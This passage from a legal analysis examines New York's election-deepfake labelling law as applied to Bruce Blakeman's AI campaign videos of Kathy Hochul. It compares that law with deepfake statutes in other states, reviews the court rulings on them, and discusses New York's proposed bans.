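Satire was a closer question. The cartoon mocked two politicians in the style of a show famous for doing so, and Blakeman could say that satirists exaggerate their opponents' positions. Election lawyer Sarah Steiner told City & State that a campaign cannot simply call something parody, and that the average viewer could reasonably believe the audio was real. The script supports her view, because a governor defending an energy mandate might well say that the transition would cause temporary hardship. A viewer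 could understand that the town hall was a joke and still believe that Hochul had said this. The soundtrack probably needed a label if the exemption depends on what viewers can tell from the content, but probably not if the maker's purpose is enough.

The September video came closer to meeting the law's definition but also had a better claim to the exemption. It used lifelike figures instead of drawings and showed an outing in the park that never happened. Goldin wrote that it looked at first like a typical campaign ad. Blakeman could argue that viewers would soon notice something artificial about the pair, but a court would have to watch the video to decide whether he was right.

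His satire defence was stronger here because the ad parodied drug commercials, whose smiling couples and lists of side effects are a familiar target for comedians. An ad that presents a governor as a pill is not meant to be taken literally. The Democrats' best reply is that many people do not watch a video to the end. Someone who scrolled past after five seconds would have seen Hochul and Mamdani enjoying a walk together, with nothing to indicate that the scene was false. Still, a judge who considered all 43 seconds would have good reason to find the ad exempt.

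In a lawsuit, Hochul would also have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a reasonable person could not tell the media from reality. That standard is hard to meet when the other side admits using AI and insists that everybody can see it. Blakeman's remark would be more persuasive about the video in which the governor robs a bank, which few voters would believe, than about a mild statement on energy policy. Mamdani also appeared in many of the videos, but he probably could not have sued because he was not on the 2026 ballot.

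### No known ruling before the election

The Board has not, as far as is known, decided Jacobs's complaint, and no court is known to have ruled on the videos. In May, City & State described the provision as untested. Goldin's article of September 25, the latest account of the complaint, still presented the violation as an allegation. News reports from August and September mention a complaint to the Board but no lawsuit by Hochul, although they do not rule one out. She had reasons to avoid court. A lawsuit would have given the videos more publicity, winning might only have added a line of text to them, and losing would have let Blakeman say that a judge agreed with him about satire.

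Hochul won the election on November 3. The Associated Press' *Democrat Kathy Hochul wins reelection for governor in New York* (2026) declared her the winner at 9:00 p.m., and *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman* (Campbell, Wuthmann and Kim, 2026) described it as an easy victory. The result is weak evidence of whether the videos misled anyone, since ABC7 New York had already called her the clear statewide leader in July. After the election, an injunction against the videos had no practical use in that race. A finding by the Board could still matter for the campaign's matching funds and for future candidates who want to claim that a cloned voice is satire.

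## How other states' laws differ, and how they have fared in court

By mid-2026, 31 states had passed laws on election deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a July survey that counts some laws courts have blocked. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated in June, also shows 31 states. It leaves out Hawaii, where a court struck the law down, and Massachusetts, where the law expired in 2025. Maryland became the 30th state in May, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Louisiana followed in June, two years after its governor vetoed two bills on the subject. Federal law still did not regulate election ads containing deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's alert from the end of June.

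Most of these states allow a deepfake that carries a label. According to MultiState, only Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas prohibit deceptive fakes even when they are labelled. Oregon probably does not belong on that list, because the Wyoming Legislature's *Survey of deepfake and synthetic media legislation* (2024) describes Oregon's law as a disclosure requirement.

The table compares New York with five other states. California's AB 2839 is no longer in force, and a federal judge has stopped Montana from enforcing its law against two plaintiffs.

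| | Type | Period | Mental state | Who can act | Penalties | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Label | All year | Actual knowledge | Depicted candidate; State Board of Elections can investigate | Injunction, costs and fees; other penalties uncertain | Exempt |
| Vermont (2026) | Label | 90 days before an election | Knowledge that the media is deceptive | Misrepresented candidate; state prosecutors | Injunction; fines of up to $1,000, or $15,000 in the worst cases | Exempt |
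| Montana (2025) | Label | 60 days | Intent to injure a candidate or party, or to deceive voters | Private plaintiffs; state regulator and prosecutors | Injunction, damages, civil and criminal penalties | Regulator has treated it as exempt |
| California AB 2839 (struck down) | Prohibition, with a label option for some speakers | 120 days before an election, sometimes 60 days after | Knowing distribution with malice | Any recipient; the government | Injunction, damages and fees | Allowed only with a label |
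| Minnesota | Prohibition | 90 days before a party convention, or once absentee voting starts | Knowledge or reckless disregard, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence the election | Prosecutors; depicted people and injured candidates | Injunction, fines, jail | No separate exemption |
| Texas | Prohibition, video only | 30 days | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the election | Prosecutors | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | No separate exemption |

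Vermont's law is the closest to New York's, but it covers fewer fakes and is tougher on violators. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026) requires a label only if a fake injures a candidate's reputation or gives voters materially false information in an attempt to sway the result. A campaign that adds an invented crowd to its own candidate's rally might therefore need a label in New York but not in Vermont. But Vermont's attorney general can demand documents and sworn answers from a suspected violator, and a knowing and intentional violation carries a fine. A second offence within five years can cost $10,000, and the $15,000 maximum applies to a repeat offender who also meant to cause violence.

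California still has a labelling law, AB 2355, which AB 2839's defeat did not affect. It requires political committees to state "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. It applies to committees rather than to everyone who distributes a fake.

### California's ban and its duty on platforms

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name "Mr. Reagan", sued to overturn two laws that California passed in September 2024. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and other plaintiffs joined the litigation, and Elon Musk's X Corp. challenged the one that applied to platforms.

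California's AB 2839 prohibited realistic fakes of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, as well as certain fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck down all of it on August 29, 2025 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025).

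The law singled out speech about elections and judged it by whether it was true. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, which Mendez regarded as viewpoint discrimination. Candidates could publish fakes of themselves with a label, as could broadcasters, but other speakers faced a ban. Because of these distinctions, he applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a state to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

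California argued that AB 2839 resembled the rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez disagreed because fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it, and defamation law lets only the injured person sue. AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely, and it let anyone who received a fake sue, even over a repost, which in his view allowed almost anyone to act as a "censorship czar".

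Judge Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden and told New Hampshire voters to stay home. The law still failed because the state had less restrictive options. It could have covered only false statements about when, where and how to vote, allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue, or relied on existing law, fact-checking and public education. Mendez also found the statute unconstitutionally vague.

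The label did not save the law, because Mendez had already found in 2024 that requiring it compelled speech. Satirists could publish a realistic fake only with a disclaimer in letters no smaller than any other text. On many videos, including Kohls's, that would have filled the screen and obscured the joke. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported that the final ruling faulted the law for both censoring and compelling speech.

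The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block certain election deepfakes and set up a system for reporting and removing them. Mendez ruled against it on August 5, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) records his reason, which was that Section 230 overrides the law. At the hearing, according to Courthouse News, he objected that the law punished companies for conduct that Section 230 clearly protects.

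The two cases show why the type of duty matters in court. A ban stops people from speaking, so the state must justify the restriction. A labelling rule lets them speak but makes them add a sentence written by the government, and the dispute is about how much that sentence burdens or distorts their message. A duty on platforms to remove other people's posts can fail under Section 230 before a judge considers the constitutional question.

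### Minnesota's ban remains in force

Minnesota prohibits people from spreading a deepfake of a candidate without the candidate's consent if they intend to injure the candidate or influence the election. The law looks more vulnerable than California's because it bans even labelled deepfakes. But the main challenges have stalled on timing and on standing, the rule that plaintiffs must show that a law threatens them with real harm.

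Kohls also sued in Minnesota, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. On February 9, 2026, the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, refused to suspend the ban while their case continued. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction, and Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that the delay undercut any claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court also found that she had standing to sue, according to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026). Her constitutional claims can therefore go forward, and the decision does not endorse the ban.

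X Corp. challenged Minnesota's law separately. In July 2025 the trial court put X's constitutional claims on hold because of the Kohls appeal, but let the company pursue its argument under Section 230, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That argument had defeated California's platform law within weeks, but it did not succeed in Minnesota. In December, Judge Laura Provinzino held that X had not shown that the law could harm it. She thought the company was unlikely to spread deepfakes with reckless disregard, according to FindLaw. The outcomes differed because California's law imposed duties on platforms, while Minnesota's ban was aimed at people who spread fakes. X amended its complaint, and the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked the judge to dismiss the amended complaint too, according to Law360's *Minn.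 AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

### Hawaii and Montana

Two rulings from 2026 bear more directly on New York, because both concern laws that allowed deepfakes with a disclaimer. Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited people from distributing a deceptive fake in reckless disregard of the risk that it would harm a candidate or change how people voted. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down at the end of January in a case brought by The Babylon Bee, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Like Mendez, she accepted that the state's interest was compelling but found the law broader than that interest justified. AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* notes that the act exempted any fake with a clearly visible disclaimer, but this was evidently not enough for the court to uphold the law.

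Within 60 days of an election, Montana's law requires a disclaimer on ads that use AI to depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. Former Republican legislator Dan Bartel and a political committee, Accountability in State Government, mailed AI images attacking state legislators' votes. One set showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, commenting on a vote to raise the gas tax, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Candidates and their allies complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices.

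In August, just before a court hearing, the commissioner concluded the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints. The case continued, and on September 16 Judge Susan Watters found that the plaintiffs had good reason to fear enforcement, given the earlier complaints and the commissioner's own actions (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). She also held that the law likely violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Her preliminary order protects only Bartel and his committee, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else.

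### Which objections would reach New York's law

These decisions come from federal courts in other parts of the country, so no New York court has to follow them. But a campaign challenging section 14-106 could take much of its argument from them.

New York's rule also depends on content, since it applies only to political communications that show something false. A challenger would therefore ask for strict scrutiny. The state would reply that the law requires disclosure and prohibits nothing, and that in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld sponsor disclaimers on political ads under a more lenient test. This is New York's best defence, but the comparison is imperfect because a "paid for by" line identifies the speaker, whereas "This video has been manipulated" comments on the message and makes the speaker sound dishonest.

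The charge of viewpoint discrimination is much weaker against New York's law than it was against California's, because New York's treats flattering fakes and smears alike. But that choice also makes the law broader. It applies all year and to fakes that injure nobody, so it is hard to defend as the least restrictive way to protect an election.

Satirists would also have less reason to object to New York's law, because it exempts satire outright, while California required them to label it. Kohls would probably not need a notice on an obvious parody. But New York's law doesn't define the exemption's terms, so satirists could still face a dispute like the one in Montana, where the regulator accepted that the mailers were satire only after the primary was over and a federal lawsuit was under way. Blakeman's campaign, which faced a similar complaint over material it called satire, could have raised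 the same concern about New York's law.

New York's size requirement for the notice could be a problem for material outside the exemption. The lettering must be "no smaller than other text", which is close to the California rule that Mendez thought would make the notice fill the screen. A judge could avoid the problem by reading "other text" to mean ordinary text rather than the biggest headline.

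New York's remedy is far milder than California's. Only depicted candidates can sue, which partly matches the narrower law that Mendez described, but he had in mind candidates who could show actual harm, and New York does not require that. New York's law also requires actual knowledge, which protects people who share a fake by mistake, whereas Hawaii's law covered reckless sharing.

New York's law exempts platforms and preserves Section 230, which avoids most of the objection that defeated AB 2655. It does not require any website to search for fakes or take them down. However, its exemptions for news organisations, paid broadcasters and platforms treat speakers differently, and Mendez counted that against California.

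### New York's attempt to add a ban

While courts elsewhere were striking down restrictions, Hochul proposed a stricter law for New York. Her January 2026 budget included a ban on distributing materially deceptive media within 90 days of an election if the distributor intended to influence the result and did not have the written consent of the person shown. New York State's *Public Protection and General Government Article VII Legislation Memorandum in Support* defended the ban, arguing that new technology had made misinformation much easier to spread and that people were using realistic fakes explicitly to sway votes.

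The ban would have applied to anyone who knew "or reasonably should know" that the media was deceptive. This would have restored the looser test that the Legislature dropped from the labelling duty in June 2024. The consequence would also have been heavier, because a distributor could no longer comply by adding a notice.

The consent requirement would also have let politicians veto convincing fakes of themselves, and few candidates would approve one in an opponent's ad, even with a large and truthful label. The First Amendment objection is strongest here because the same section of New York's law already required labels, which are less restrictive than a ban. To defend the ban, the state would have needed evidence that labels do not work.

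The proposal also required political communications with deceptive media to contain provenance data (information embedded in a file about its origin) identifying the user who had created or changed it. This could have helped investigators trace anonymous fakes, but it would also have exposed private citizens who wanted to criticise a politician anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a local tax vote. The burden on campaigns would have been lighter, because they already have to put their names on paid material.

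The same budget also contained Part R, which made it a crime to knowingly mislead voters with false information about elections. A first offence could bring up to a year in jail and a fine of $100 to $500. A law of this kind that covered only lies about the time, place or manner of voting would resemble one of the alternatives that Mendez recommended. It would apply to a false text message about polling hours, whether or not anyone had used AI.

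Lawmakers left the deepfake ban out of the final budget, and Newsday correctly reported in August that New York had none. Assembly member Clyde Vanel had introduced a standalone version, A10715, on March 27. According to the New York State Assembly text, it dropped the provenance rule and required actual knowledge, but covered a much longer period. The ban would have run from the first day candidates could collect petition signatures, in late winter, to the day after the election. For a November race, that is more than eight months.

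Vanel's bill kept the existing exemptions and applied them to the ban. A station could therefore have been paid to run a prohibited ad if it had told the buyer to label deceptive media, even though a label would not have made the ad lawful for the buyer. Public Citizen lists the bill as having failed in June.

On July 29, Assembly member Sarahana Shrestha introduced a bill that went further. A11646 would replace the label with a year-round ban on materially deceptive media in political communications, subject to the same exemptions. It would also remove the words "actual knowledge", so the ban itself would cover a volunteer who innocently forwarded a fake. Offenders would forfeit up to $10,000 per offence plus three times what they had spent on making and promoting the media, and the money would go to local election boards. The multiplier would add little for a video that a campaign generated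 for a few dollars and posted for free, so the fixed sum would be the main deterrent. The bill went to the Assembly's election committee after the regular session had ended, and Shrestha will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Legislature meets in January.

### Whether a label is enough

The case for a ban, and much of the case against one, depends on how well voters can protect themselves once they are told that something is fake. In the California case, the state's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert answered that X's Community Notes, which are user-written corrections shown under posts, and its chatbot Grok were already flagging misinformation on a large scale. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs because California had the burden of proof and had not shown that such alternatives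 would fail.

That evidence concerned corrections that other people add after publication. A label in the ad itself reaches viewers together with the fake, and it stays in the file when someone downloads and reposts it. But it depends on the cooperation of the person who made the fake. A campaign with a reputation to protect may comply, while an anonymous hoaxer has little reason to. Community Notes can flag the hoaxer's post without the hoaxer's cooperation.

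How much a label can help also depends on its wording. New York's notice says an image has been "manipulated", which could mean anything from a retouched face to an invented riot. California requires committees to disclose that they used AI, but this doesn't show whether the scene is false. Vermont's notice is the most informative of the three because it adds that the media "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur".

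Vermont also requires the notice to stay on screen for the entire video, so a disclosure only at the end, like the one on many of Blakeman's AI videos, would not comply.
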